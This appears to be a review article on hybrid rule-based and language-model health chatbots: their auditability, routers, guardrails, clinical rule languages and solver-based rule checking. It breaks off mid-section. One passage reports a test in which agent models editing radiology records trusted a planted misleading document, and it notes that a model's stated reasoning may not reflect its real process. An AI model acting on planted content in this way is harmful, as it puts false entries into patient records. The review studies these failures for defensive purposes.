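# Hybrid rule-based and neural dialogue systems in healthcare: design, audit and certification

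## Rules, language models and what an audit asks of them

A health dialogue system is a computer program that converses with patients about their health, by text or voice. Some of these programs check symptoms, some remind people to take their medicine, and others coach patients through diabetes, weight loss or depression. Researchers also call them chatbots or conversational agents. There are three kinds, which differ in how they produce a reply. In a rule-based system, the questions, decisions and replies all follow rules or scripts that people wrote beforehand. In an end-to-end system, a language model (a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word) reads the conversation and produces the reply, with no separate component for making decisions. A hybrid system uses a neural model for some of the work, usually the language, and explicit rules or logic for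 the rest.

Someone, perhaps a hospital safety officer, a regulator or a lawyer, will eventually have to check what a healthcare dialogue system told a patient. What they can find out depends a good deal on the kind of system.

### One message through the system

A patient might type, "So thirsty all week, and my sugar was 152 this morning before breakfast." A common design in healthcare passes the message through a chain of components. *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025) describes this chain stage by stage.

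The understanding component comes first. It identifies what the patient is trying to do (here, report a reading) and fills in named fields, such as "fasting glucose = 152" and "thirst = yes". Getting these structured facts from free speech or text is called extraction. Even this short message calls for some judgement, since the patient never wrote the word "fasting" and gave no unit. A voice system needs a speech recogniser before this stage, and any word it gets wrong affects every later stage.

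Next, the dialogue manager tracks what the conversation has established so far, such as an earlier answer that no doctor has ever diagnosed diabetes, and selects an action. A rule for this case might advise a laboratory blood test if fasting glucose is 126 mg/dL or higher and the patient has no known diabetes. The usual diagnostic threshold is 126 mg/dL, and doctors normally confirm a result with a second test. The program that applies written rules to structured facts is called a rule engine. The manager could also ask another question or escalate, which means passing the conversation to a clinician, a crisis line or emergency care.

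The last stage puts the chosen action into words. Many systems do this by inserting values, such as the number 152, into template sentences that people wrote and approved in advance.

| Stage | Rule-based system | End-to-end system | Hybrid system (a common division) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the message | Keyword patterns, menus or forms | The language model | A neural model extracts structured facts |
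| Deciding what to do | Written rules or a flowchart | The same model, with no separate step | A rule engine works on the extracted facts |
| Composing the reply | Templates | The same model | Templates, or a language model that words the decision |

The end-to-end model doesn't literally have the separate stages listed in its column. Its reply may well depend on the 152 and the missing breakfast, and may match the rule's reply exactly, but nobody can point to the place in the program where it compared 152 with 126. Developers can have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, but that text may not describe what actually produced the answer.

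A separate dialogue manager does not guarantee readable rules either. Aftab describes managers that use neural networks to learn, by trial and reward, which action to choose. An auditor could see the facts that went into such a system and the action that came out, but no rule connecting them. Hybrids can also split the work by risk instead of by stage. The HIV chatbot that Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues describe in *SafeGenChat* gives generated answers to low-risk questions and verified answers to the rest.

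### From ELIZA to language models

ELIZA, a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the best-known early dialogue system and ran entirely on written rules (Weizenbaum, 1966). It scanned each typed sentence for keywords, preferred the highest-ranked one, and tried the patterns attached to it. One pattern matched any sentence containing "you" and later "me", so ELIZA could take "hate" from "It seems that you hate me" and reply "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it made a content-free remark or returned to something from earlier in the conversation. The rules were stored as data in a script separate from the program, so anyone could give ELIZA a new subject or language without changing its code.

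Weizenbaum explained that his most famous script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. The person typing assumes the request has a purpose and credits the program with knowledge and insight it does not have.

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used rules to advise physicians on antibiotics for dangerous infections. Medical experts supplied its rules as conditional sentences, each with a number for the strength of the evidence. The program worked backwards: to identify an organism, it looked for rules that could establish the identity, then for the facts those rules required, asking the physician for any that only the physician could give. It also kept a tree that recorded every goal it had pursued, which rules it had tried, and why any of them had failed.

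That tree allowed MYCIN to answer questions about its own reasoning. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues print a session in which the program asks whether a patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN replies with Rule 37: the organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and if the infection also began outside hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria. The physician can then type HOW to learn where any of those facts came from. For the gram stain, MYCIN answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question. The trace ends at whatever the user entered. MYCIN's users were doctors answering specific questions, so the program never had to extract facts from a patient's own account.

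MYCIN was never used on the wards. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the team recounts that they had meant to test it in the hospital but did not. They retired its infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978 despite good results on paper.

Later dialogue systems for patients mostly used the chain of components set out above. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (Zhi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the technology developed from there. The chains handled structured tasks such as booking appointments, but a mistake in one component spread to the next. Retrieval systems came next and matched a patient's question to a stored answer. They kept to vetted facts but handled unusual questions poorly. Language models then made it possible to reply fluently to almost any question, but with the risk of plausible false statements.

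Commercial products moved the same way. Woebot, a therapy chatbot founded in 2017, seems to have relied on scripted logic until the company discontinued the app in 2025. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* connects the closure with uncertain regulation and a general preference for more adaptive systems. Woebot's competitor Wysa began with rules and now runs generative AI inside what it calls a deterministic framework. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* reports that rule-based programs often miss the point of ambiguous or unexpected messages and fall back on generic comforting phrases, much as ELIZA did.

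### Four questions for an auditor

An audit, in the definition of Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, is a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation against standards fixed in advance. It can take in a whole organisation, its training data and its paperwork. When the subject is one piece of advice to one patient, it comes down to four questions:

1. What happened?
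2. What caused it?
3. Would it happen again?
4. What change would have altered it?

To say what happened, an auditor needs a record with the right fields. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database query but not what the program asked for or what came back, so nobody can reconstruct the event. The paper also proves that if a policy depends on a field the log never stores, no one can determine from the log whether the system complied, however many events it holds. Suppose a clinic forbids advice on a glucose reading until the system has confirmed the unit. If the log has no field for that confirmation, an auditor cannot use it to identify breaches. Nian and colleagues also want an auditor to establish whether the system followed policy and who was responsible. Both verdicts depend on the four answers. Bad glucose advice might trace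 back to the patient's typing, the extraction, the clinician who wrote the rule or the person who worded the template.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) found in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that people who demand an explanation for a decision usually want to know whether certain inputs affected it, and how. They might ask for the main factors, or why two similar cases came out differently. The decision-maker's own account may not answer these questions, because, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions after the fact.

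Checking whether a dialogue system would respond the same way again depends partly on keeping its old versions. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes running ELIZA's original code, found in Weizenbaum's archives with two early versions of the therapist script. The researchers instead used the script published in 1966, with its misprints corrected, and the program reproduced the published conversation except in two places. A language model is harder to check because it usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same message differently even if the model hasn't changed.

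The question about change is which difference in the facts would have produced a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the standard example of a refused loan, which the applicant would have got with an income of £45,000. Similarly, the system would not have advised the thirsty patient to have a blood test if the reading had been 120. This is more informative than a list of factors, because a system can take a fact into account without that fact changing the result. An auditor can test any of the three kinds of system this way, without seeing inside it, by changing one fact and running the conversation again, although one run may not be enough with a language model.

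### Auditable, accurate, explainable, safe

A system can pass all four questions and still give bad advice. Suppose the clinician who entered the glucose rule swapped two digits and typed 162 for 126. The system now tells the patient with a reading of 152 that it is normal. An auditor can establish that the system extracted the right number and applied the rule as written, and that the threshold caused the error. The same error will affect every patient without known diabetes whose reading is between 126 and 161. Correcting the threshold will fix it, but the system will keep misleading these patients until somebody carries out the audit.

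MYCIN is a real and less clear-cut example. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN and to nine human prescribers, from a medical student to Stanford faculty. Eight outside specialists then rated the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members. MYCIN's prescriptions covered the treatable pathogen in all ten cases, but in three cases they did not get majority approval. For one infection, with *Listeria*, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone where most of the specialists used two drugs. Anyone could have followed the rules that led to penicillin, but that would not have settled whether penicillin alone was enough. The specialists did not always agree with each other, so "wrong" here means wrong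 in the judgment of most of them.

Explainability concerns whether people can understand how a system reaches its decisions. Verma and colleagues distinguish it from auditability, the capacity for independent evaluation, which a system can have whether or not it is explainable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists auditability and legibility as separate principles for managing autonomous AI agents. MYCIN's rules were fully auditable but only partly legible. William Clancey, one of its developers, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that such rules compress an underlying model of disease, and that only this deeper knowledge, which the rules did not contain, can justify them. A causal fact (streptomycin can cause deafness) took the same form as a coincidence (more left-handed patients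 at one hospital had caught *E. coli*), so a physician reading the trace could not tell them apart from their form.

Safety depends on how much harm errors do, and an accuracy score may not reflect this. Aftab gives the example of a disease that affects 1% of people, where a program that always answers "no disease" is 99% accurate but misses every patient who has it. In cancer screening, a false alarm causes anxiety and perhaps a biopsy, but a missed case may be fatal. Aftab therefore prefers a screening system that catches 99% of cancers, with many false alarms, to one that catches only half but whose alarms are nearly always correct.

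### Why health is a hard case

Patients often cannot check the answer, because they usually ask about things they cannot judge themselves, such as whether 152 is worrying. Aydin and colleagues warn that users may take a reply as authoritative even when the system is unreliable, and they cite evidence that references in a chatbot's answer raise people's trust even when the references are random. The system also works from limited information. Zhi and colleagues treat the patient's true condition as a hidden state and each message as a noisy sign of it, so a good system has to keep several possibilities open and revise their probabilities as answers come in. If a patient leaves out a symptom, or does not know that it matters, even a flawless set of rules can produce the wrong conclusion.

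The harm can be severe, and many people are exposed to it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of users had turned to language models for their mental health. Moore and colleagues, as reported in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework*, found that widely used models responded inappropriately to roughly one in five clinically sensitive prompts and did worst with delusions. Aftab reports a comparison in which older assistants that accepted unrestricted questions failed more than half the time when the situation needed medical expertise, and some of their answers could have harmed people who followed them.

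Some products also need a regulator's permission, and a small difference in function can determine whether a product does. According to Aftab's summary of the British medicines regulator's guidance, a symptom checker is a medical device if it matches a person's symptoms to possible conditions, indicates how likely a match is or makes recommendations for the conditions entered. A program is not a medical device if it only provides reference information or directs the user to suitable care, such as a family doctor.

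## Choosing which decisions the rules make

The designer of a hybrid system must choose which decisions to take away from the language model. As a starting point, Zhi and colleagues propose that a separate tool should handle anything a fixed formula can settle, such as a drug dose or a risk score, because language models are unreliable at exact calculation. In *Thesis Proposal*, Tayal and Di Eugenio (2025) mention an extreme case in which a heart-failure assistant built on T5, a small and now dated language model, correctly identified the details of a food but gave the right salt content only 2% of the time.

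Most of a conversation depends on decisions that don't follow a formula. A person or program has to choose the next question, notice an emergency and judge when it has enough information. There are four main ways to divide this work, and one product can combine several.

| Division of work | Order of control | What holds whatever the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Extract, then reason | A model turns the message into facts, and an engine decides | The same facts always give the same decision |
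| Fixed flow | A flowchart or similar structure sets the stage of the conversation, and models work within it | The conversation moves only along links that the designers drew |
| Router | A check sorts each message towards a model or towards vetted answers | Every message on the vetted side gets text that people approved |
| Act, then check | A model drafts a reply or action, and rules pass, change or block it | Nothing goes out that breaks a rule on the facts the rules received |

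### The model extracts, an engine decides

In the glucose example, a model found "152" in the patient's message and a rule compared it with 126. The SymptomWise system (Henry, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) divides the work the same way for whole sets of symptoms. A language model picks the symptoms out of the patient's text, and the program matches each one to the nearest entry in a "codex", a list of symptoms and diseases that medical experts maintain. This produces a row of ones and zeros, with one digit for each symptom in the codex. An engine then scores every disease by which of its expected symptoms are present, which are missing, and which of the patient's other symptoms fit it badly. A language model may explain the resulting ranking to the user, but it is not meant to add a diagnosis.

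The same row of symptom values always gives the same ranking, and every diagnosis comes from the codex, but the row may not describe the patient accurately. Each symptom has only two possible values, so the engine would have to treat a symptom that nobody has asked about as either yes or no. A disease that the experts left out of the codex cannot appear in the ranking, and the program classified at least one normal pattern as a disease because it looks only for diseases.

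Henry and colleagues tested SymptomWise on 42 written cases in child neurology, not on patients. The reference diagnosis for each case was the consensus of four neurologists. The program ranked that diagnosis first in 30 cases (71%, 95% confidence interval 55% to 84%) and among its top five in 37 (88%). The company keeps its scoring formula secret, so an outside auditor could confirm that a ranking repeats but could not check why a headache counted for more in one disease than in another.

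The engine can also work with probabilities. Suppose 2% of patients with a certain complaint have a particular condition, and that a symptom occurs in 80% of people with the condition and 10% of people without it. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a patient who reports the symptom has the condition:

0.02 × 0.80 / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 14%

The next answer would update the 14% in the same way. The result is a probability, but the calculation is deterministic, so an auditor who has the numbers can redo it by hand.

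Infermedica, a company that makes symptom checkers, put a language model in front of an engine of this type in 2025. Its *Launching Conversational Triage* reports a test on 120 written cases against GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that later ones have overtaken. The company says its system was more accurate, but gives no accuracy figures. It also says GPT-4o recommended more urgent care than needed 10 percentage points more often. The hybrid asked an average of 18.0 questions, compared with 7.1 for GPT-4o. In a usability study of more than 17,000 real users, completion rates approached 60%, but the announcement does not report how often the advice suited those users. The system was not yet a certified medical device. Later that year, Infermedica reported European certification for its Triage, Intake and Follow-up modules in *Not all AI is created equal. We’ve got MDR Class IIb certification*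 (2025).

### A fixed flow, with models serving its steps

A finite-state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them only along permitted links. *CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for a national telehealth platform in Russia. The machine has six states: greeting the patient, collecting information, proposing a diagnosis and a specialist, moderation, emergency, and free dialogue. Trained classifiers process each message to determine, for example, whether it describes an emergency or whether the system has asked enough questions. The machine changes state according to their outputs, and a script or a language model then produces the reply for that state. If no link applies, the machine goes to a default state.

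The rules therefore fix what CLARITY does in an emergency, but a statistical classifier decides whether there is one. On 682 conversations labelled by three physicians, the classifier caught 49% of the emergencies, and 72% of its alarms were correct. The team estimates that about 7% of conversations are real emergencies, so in 1,000 conversations the classifier would catch about 34 emergencies and miss about 36. The team chose the threshold deliberately, because every alarm goes to an on-call doctor and may lead to an ambulance, and the clinical stakeholders wanted few false alarms. The stakeholders rely on a standard questionnaire about warning signs, which every user sees, to catch the emergencies the classifier misses.

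The language model also makes the diagnosis, proposing several conditions and picking a specialist for each. The state machine only ensures that this happens after the questions. CLARITY's first choice of specialist matched the experts' choice 77% of the time in 360 test conversations, in which doctors and an actor played the patients.

Real patients used CLARITY in two pilots, one with 1,534 consultations and the other with 55,856 dialogues. Consultations in the first pilot took 2 minutes 13 seconds on average. Of the users surveyed, 18.2% found the consultations fully useful and 54.5% partly useful, while 31% said the system had asked too few questions. Nobody tracked what happened to the patients afterwards, so the pilots cannot show whether the referrals were good for them.

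A flowchart can also make the clinical decision. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, used 100 charts from the American Medical Association's family guide, each a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in advice such as self-care or an emergency visit. One model chooses the chart, another interprets each answer, and a third talks to the patient. The system moves to the next question only when the interpreting model marks the answer as certain, and it can only recommend actions that the chart contains.

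The system may still follow the wrong chart, or the wrong branch of the right one. It was tested only on synthetic patients. In 2,000 opening statements written by language models, its first choice of chart was right 84.66% of the time, so about one patient in seven would start on the wrong one. The right chart was among its top three matches 95.29% of the time, and Liu and colleagues suggest showing patients all three.

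Once on a chart, the system handled 99.10% of 37,200 synthetic answers acceptably, including cases where it misread the answer but stayed where it was because its confidence was low. It did worst with short replies, misreading 1.89% of them with high confidence and moving on. If the errors are independent, that rate would put about one in eight conversations with seven short replies on a wrong branch.

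Patients also don't answer only yes or no. Tayal and Di Eugenio are designing a system to advise heart-failure patients on exercise, and they began with 16 conversation paths drawn up with clinicians. A patient who is asked about exercise may reply that they can walk a short way but need breaks to catch their breath, which already answers the next question. To let a conversation skip steps, they turned each path into a sequence of dialogue acts, which are labels for what each turn does, and generated every possible subsequence. The resulting schema graph has 1,078 dialogue states. They plan to train one model on the graph to predict the next act and use another to word the reply. This would lose part of the guarantee, since a trained model can predict an act that the graph does not permit. The design is a thesis proposal and has not yet been evaluated.

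The lightest kind of flow control is a single gate in an otherwise free conversation. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) blocks any diagnosis until the system has covered eight points that doctors use to describe a symptom: onset, location, duration, character, what makes it better or worse, whether it spreads, timing and severity. A language model acting as a nurse tags each question, and the program ticks off the matching point. If the model signals that it is ready while points are missing, the program returns it to questioning with a list of them.

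With the gate, the model covered an average of 6.4 of the eight points before moving to a diagnosis, up from 2.4 without it. The average stayed below eight mainly because the test ended each interview after 15 turns and went on to the diagnosis even if points remained. The program also ticks a point when the model asks about it, before the patient has replied, so it would count a history as complete even if the patient answered "I don't know" on all eight points.

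In 150 simulated cases, the system without the gate reached the right diagnosis 38.0% of the time. Adding the gate alone lowered this to 32.7%. The full system reached 49.3%, but it generated five sets of diagnoses instead of one, and a case counted as correct if any set contained the right diagnosis. Those extra chances could account for much of the gain. The experiment therefore provides evidence that the gate leads to more questions, but not that it improves diagnosis by itself.

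### A router between vetted and generated answers

SafeGenChat, the HIV chatbot that Aydin and colleagues describe, has a vetted side with 47 questions and answers from UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, first drafts an answer with the two most similar vetted pairs as context. The user then gets the vetted side's response instead of the draft in any of these cases:

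1. The risk score of the question is above 0.8.
2. The vetted side has handled fewer than 15 questions so far.
3. A score that combines the model's confidence, its past record and the risk of the draft does not exceed 0.5.
4. A vetted answer to the question exists, and the draft's similarity to it does not exceed 0.6.

If there is no vetted answer to compare the draft with, the program treats the draft as correct. Questions outside the 47 with vetted answers therefore get the least checking, although the model has the least information for answering them.

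The risk score comes from a list of keywords. For example, "medication" is a high-risk word and "die" is an unacceptable one. "When did Freddie Mercury die?" would therefore go to the vetted side, which is unlikely to have an answer. A patient who asks about skipping "my pills" might be treated as an ordinary case if "pills" is not on the list. The router guarantees approved text only for the messages it sends to the vetted side, where an unusual but serious question gets a stock answer or a refusal.

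Aydin and colleagues did not test the routing, and no patients took part. They tested a possible replacement for the keyword list, IBM's harm classifier Granite Guardian, on the 47 UNAIDS pairs. It passed 43 and flagged either the question alone or the question with its answer in the other four, even though all the pairs came from a trusted health agency.

*Minimizing Chat-Bot Risks in Telemedical Applications* (Stock, Gerdes and colleagues, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2024) describes a chatbot on a platform for people with neurodegenerative diseases. A language model routes each message by assigning it to a use case. Questions about diagnosis or medication get predefined responses, while small talk and appointments go to a language model. If the routing model misclassifies a medication question, a language model may answer it instead of the patient getting a predefined response.

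The same system has a firmer control in its symptom diary, where a model asks one question at a time and summarises the answers for a doctor to read later. The model could not reliably detect when a report was finished, so the patient now has to type CONFIRM or CANCEL, and the program saves the summary only after CONFIRM. Misspellings can interfere with this step, and the team suggests adding a button. Stock and colleagues say that in-house tests showed better accuracy than a language model alone, but they give no figures. The system did poorly in medical situations that its rules did not cover, and emergency detection and a clinical user study were still planned.

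A router reduces flexibility less when the system's job is narrow. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes CareConnect, an appointment-booking assistant that uses fixed rules to interrupt the conversation in an emergency and to refuse medical questions. These rules do little to limit people who only want an appointment.

### The model acts, rules check

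The last division leaves the model free to write or do what it likes, and the rules come in just before the result takes effect. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built such a guardrail (a separate check on what a system puts out) for mental-health chatbots. After the chatbot has drafted a reply, a language model answers 16 factual questions about the message and the draft, though an exact text search overrides one of its answers. Four rules, which two trainee clinical psychologists settled, then apply:

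- In a crisis or a conversation about self-harm, the reply must contain a crisis line.
- If the patient's condition is moderate or worse, it must refer them to a professional.
- It must never give a dose or instructions for taking a medicine that it names.
- Where self-harm or disordered eating is involved, it must not set numerical targets or approve of the behaviour.

The program passes the draft, adds a referral line or replaces it with a fallback message. The same 16 facts always lead to the same decision. But a reply that satisfies all four rules can still be bad advice, and 15 of the 16 facts depend on the model's reading.

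When the model cannot determine a fact, the program assumes the more dangerous possibility. To measure the downside, Lyu and colleagues tested the system on 500 health prompts that sounded risky but that most automatic filters had judged harmless. The guardrail left only 56 replies unchanged, added a referral line to 364 and replaced the other 80. No patients used the system, and the team does not consider it ready for them.

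Checks matter more when a model can change a medical record, because other people will rely on what it writes. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks in October 2026 on six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol. The models filled in radiology documents for invented patients, such as a note on who had been told about a finding. Some versions of a case included a document with a plausible but misleading statement, such as an outside letter that named the wrong side of the body. With only ordinary access permissions in place, the models made at least one serious error in 19.4% of the 546 attempts. Adding eleven fixed rules lowered the rate to 16.7%, but this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the change: −6.1 to +0.5 percentage points). When a second language model also checked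 each entry, the rate fell to 13.2%.

The kind of error helps explain why the rules achieved so little. Some rules check whether a cited source exists and is current, but in the misleading versions, 58% of the false statements cited the altered document, which did exist. The models had read it and treated its contents as true. A rule can check whether a source exists much more easily than whether it is reliable. The rules also blocked many harmless actions, which made up between 64% and 68% of all those blocked. The models could revise a blocked action and try again, and the share of tasks they completed correctly did not measurably fall.

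### How to choose

The severity of a wrong output should weigh most. The model can give directions to the clinic, but if a mistake could injure someone, as with an insulin dose, a rule should make the decision rather than check the model's output, because a check catches only the errors that somebody foresaw. The same applies to the rule's trigger. CLARITY's emergency protocol does nothing for patients whose emergencies its classifier misses, so a service that expects emergencies needs a sensitive trigger and enough staff to handle the false alarms.

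Strict rules also need an agreed standard to encode. Designers could turn the glucose threshold and the American Medical Association's charts into an engine or a flow because both already existed. Tayal and Di Eugenio found no existing scheme for conversations about exercise in heart failure, so they had to draw up their own. In mental health, even experts disagree. Lyu and colleagues had two clinicians label the same 94 messages, and they disagreed about the crisis-line rule on 14 of them. Where no such agreement exists, a few clear prohibitions on what the model may say are easier to defend than a script for the whole conversation.

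The range of questions patients ask matters almost as much. Someone reporting a blood sugar reading will tolerate a fixed sequence of prompts, but someone newly diagnosed may ask about food, work, sex and travel in one message, which a flowchart can't accommodate. A diabetes service could reasonably use a rule engine for readings, vetted answers for questions about medicines, and a language model for recipes, with a check on its replies. Each boundary between these parts adds a place where a message can be misrouted.

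Rules also need maintenance. Infermedica says that more than 40 doctors maintain its system daily and that its clinicians have put in over 140,000 hours. CLARITY needs a new flow for each specialty it adds. Four rules on a model's output should need less work, but they depend on a model that reads the conversation, which also needs maintenance. When Lyu and colleagues revised their rules, they also reworded the questions that the model answers about each conversation, and the share of replies that the guardrail replaced rose from 6% to 16%. Applying the new rules to the facts extracted with the old questions changed only one outcome in 500, so nearly all of the increase came from the rewording. A clinic should therefore budget for retesting the extraction after every edit, as well as for editing the rules.

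## Writing clinical rules and checking them before use

Clinicians write guidelines for other clinicians, who can fill in what the text leaves out. A computer can't, so somebody has to turn each recommendation into named facts, conditions and actions, and decide which rule takes priority when two apply and what happens when a fact is missing. This is slow work, but other programs can then search the rules for mistakes before any patient uses the system.

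### From guideline to program

John Fox, a cognitive scientist who began working on medical AI in the 1970s, spent much of his career on this problem. In the early 1990s he set up a project called RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions) to design programs that people could trust with decisions in hazardous settings, as he told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *John Fox on AI safety* (2014). His group at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London also developed PROforma, a language for writing guidelines that a computer can carry out. Fox, Johns and colleagues (1996), in *PROforma*, build a guideline from four kinds of task:

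- An enquiry obtains a fact, such as a laboratory result, from a person or a database.
- A decision chooses between options.
- An action happens outside the computer, such as an injection.
- A plan groups other tasks and sets their order.

Every decision follows the same template, which lists the options, the arguments for and against each, the information the decision requires, and the "commitment rules" that determine when the program may decide. The guideline's writers first draw the tasks as a diagram that medical specialists can read, then fill in the templates. In an early application for acute asthma, the program grades the attack from mild to life-threatening and follows the matching branch. Two "watchdog" decisions monitor the patient's record for hazards.

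The tasks give each rule a context. Bury, Fox and Sutton, in *The PROforma guideline specification language*, point out that the same condition can call for different responses, depending on whether it is part of a diagnosis, a requirement for a treatment or a reason to withhold a drug. People who write plain rules often rely on careful wording to make each rule apply only in the right situation, so moving the rules to another system can be hazardous.

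*Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge* (Fox, Khan and colleagues, 2020) describes how an experienced PROforma author and clinical advisers began turning the COVID-19 guidance from *BMJ Best Practice* into a program in March 2020. After about three weeks they had a working but incomplete model with 46 defined facts, 10 clinical situations such as triage, and eight main decisions. Some rules only translate a measurement into a concept, such as counting a temperature above 38.6 as a fever. In the decisions, when an argument's condition holds, the program records the argument as a reason for or against a diagnosis and shows it to the user. Authors usually start with unweighted arguments and add numerical weights if they have the data.

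A dialogue system can also take its questions from PROforma's enquiries. *Automatic generation of spoken dialogue from medical plans and ontologies* (2006) describes how the EU-funded HOMEY project combined the task structure of a guideline with a dictionary of medical concepts to generate spoken dialogue automatically. The team evaluated the method in a decision aid for general practitioners.

### When a fact is missing

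Many logic languages treat a statement as false if nobody has recorded it. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these languages for cancer guidelines from NICE, which issues clinical guidance for England and Wales. One of its rules offers a special CT scan to people who have pancreatic abnormalities but no jaundice. If nobody recorded whether the patient has jaundice, the program concludes that there is none and offers the scan.

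The same convention can make a program miss an emergency. *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) includes a short program that diagnoses stable angina when a patient has chest pain on exertion, at least one risk factor and no record of raised troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. A patient who has never had a troponin test meets the last condition, as does one with a normal result. The program could label a heart attack as stable angina because nobody had done the test.

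A safer design gives each fact a third value, "unknown", and requires each rule's author to decide how the rule handles it. The SymptomWise engine described earlier has no such value. PROforma lets authors mark information as mandatory, so that the program cannot commit to a decision without it. Facts also go out of date. OpenClinical, a platform for sharing PROforma models, documents an expression that makes a program ask about a cough if the answer is unknown or more than a day old.

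### An insulin rule, worked through

The rules below are an illustration and not medical advice. A patient takes 20 units of long-acting insulin a day and has a fasting glucose target of 80–130 mg/dL. The program stores the current dose, the last three fasting readings, and the patient's answer to a question about new symptoms. It checks the rules from top to bottom and stops at the first one that applies.

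| Rule | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low reading | Any of the three readings is below 70 | Subtract 2 units and alert the clinician |
| New symptom | The patient reports a new symptom | Lock the dose and alert the clinician |
| Missing fact | A reading or the answer about symptoms is missing | Keep the dose and ask for the fact |
| High average | The mean is above 130, and 2 units are at most 20% of the dose | Add 2 units |
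| On target | The mean is between 80 and 130 | Keep the dose |

Suppose the readings are 152, 148 and 160, and the patient has no new symptoms. The rule trace, which lists the facts the program used and the rules it applied, would look like this:

| Rule | Facts and calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low reading | 152, 148 and 160 are all at least 70 | Does not apply |
| New symptom | Answer: no | Does not apply |
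| Missing fact | Three readings and one answer present | Does not apply |
| High average | (152 + 148 + 160) / 3 = 153.3, above 130; 2 / 20 = 10%, under the 20% cap | Applies: 20 + 2 = 22 units |

If the same patient also reports blurred vision, the trace ends at the "New symptom" rule. The dose stays at 20 units until a clinician unlocks it, even though the readings are as high as before.

Now suppose there is no new symptom, but the next morning's reading is 62. The last three readings are then 148, 160 and 62, with a mean of 123.3. The "Low reading" rule comes first and lowers the dose to 18. A program that used only the mean would leave the dose at 20, because 123.3 is within the target range.

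A patient with both blurred vision and a reading of 62 would also have their dose reduced to 18, because "Low reading" is listed above "New symptom". If the two rules were swapped, the dose would stay locked at 20 despite the low reading. The order of the rules is therefore a clinical decision, and a clinician should approve it along with the rules.

### Finding gaps, conflicts and dead rules

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions, or shows that none exist. *Model Checking Clinical Decision Support Systems Using SMT* (2019) proposes using SMT solvers to check the rules in clinical decision-support software.

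To find gaps, the checker uses the solver to search for a patient to whom no rule applies. The insulin table has two gaps. If all three readings are 75, none is below 70, but the mean is below 80, so no rule covers the patient. The second gap affects a patient who takes 8 units and has three readings of 150. "High average" does not apply because adding 2 units would be a 25% rise, which exceeds the cap, and "On target" does not apply because the mean is too high. A patient whose glucose is always too high would therefore get no answer. A final rule that keeps the dose and alerts the clinician in all other cases closes both gaps.

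A conflict is a case that meets the conditions of two rules with different actions. Readings of 60, 190 and 200 have a mean of 150, so they satisfy both "Low reading" and "High average". The fixed order selects the lower dose here, but not every rule language has a fixed order. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* (Sutton, Taylor and Earle, 2006) describes a PROforma system that monitored people with high blood pressure at their local pharmacies. The system could refer a patient urgently or ask them to return in two, four or eight weeks. The rest of the software assumed that only one of these actions would be active at a time, but PROforma had no way to state, check or enforce this. It therefore fell short of the original requirements for the language, which Bury and colleagues list as including automatic consistency checks.

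A rule can never apply if an earlier rule covers all the same patients. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts lung cancer patients into nine treatment situations with rules in a fixed order. One rule covers patients whose cancer has spread, carries a driver mutation and has progressed after earlier treatment. The next covers all remaining patients whose cancer has spread and carries a driver mutation. If an editor swapped the two, the broader rule would apply to all of these patients, and those whose treatment had failed would get advice meant for patients starting treatment. The program would run without an error message, but a solver would show that no patient could ever reach the narrower rule.

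### Proving that the dose cannot rise after a low reading

A solver can also prove that the rules have a particular property, such as "no increase after a low reading". The checker gives it the insulin rules together with the opposite of the property:

some reading < 70, and new dose > current dose

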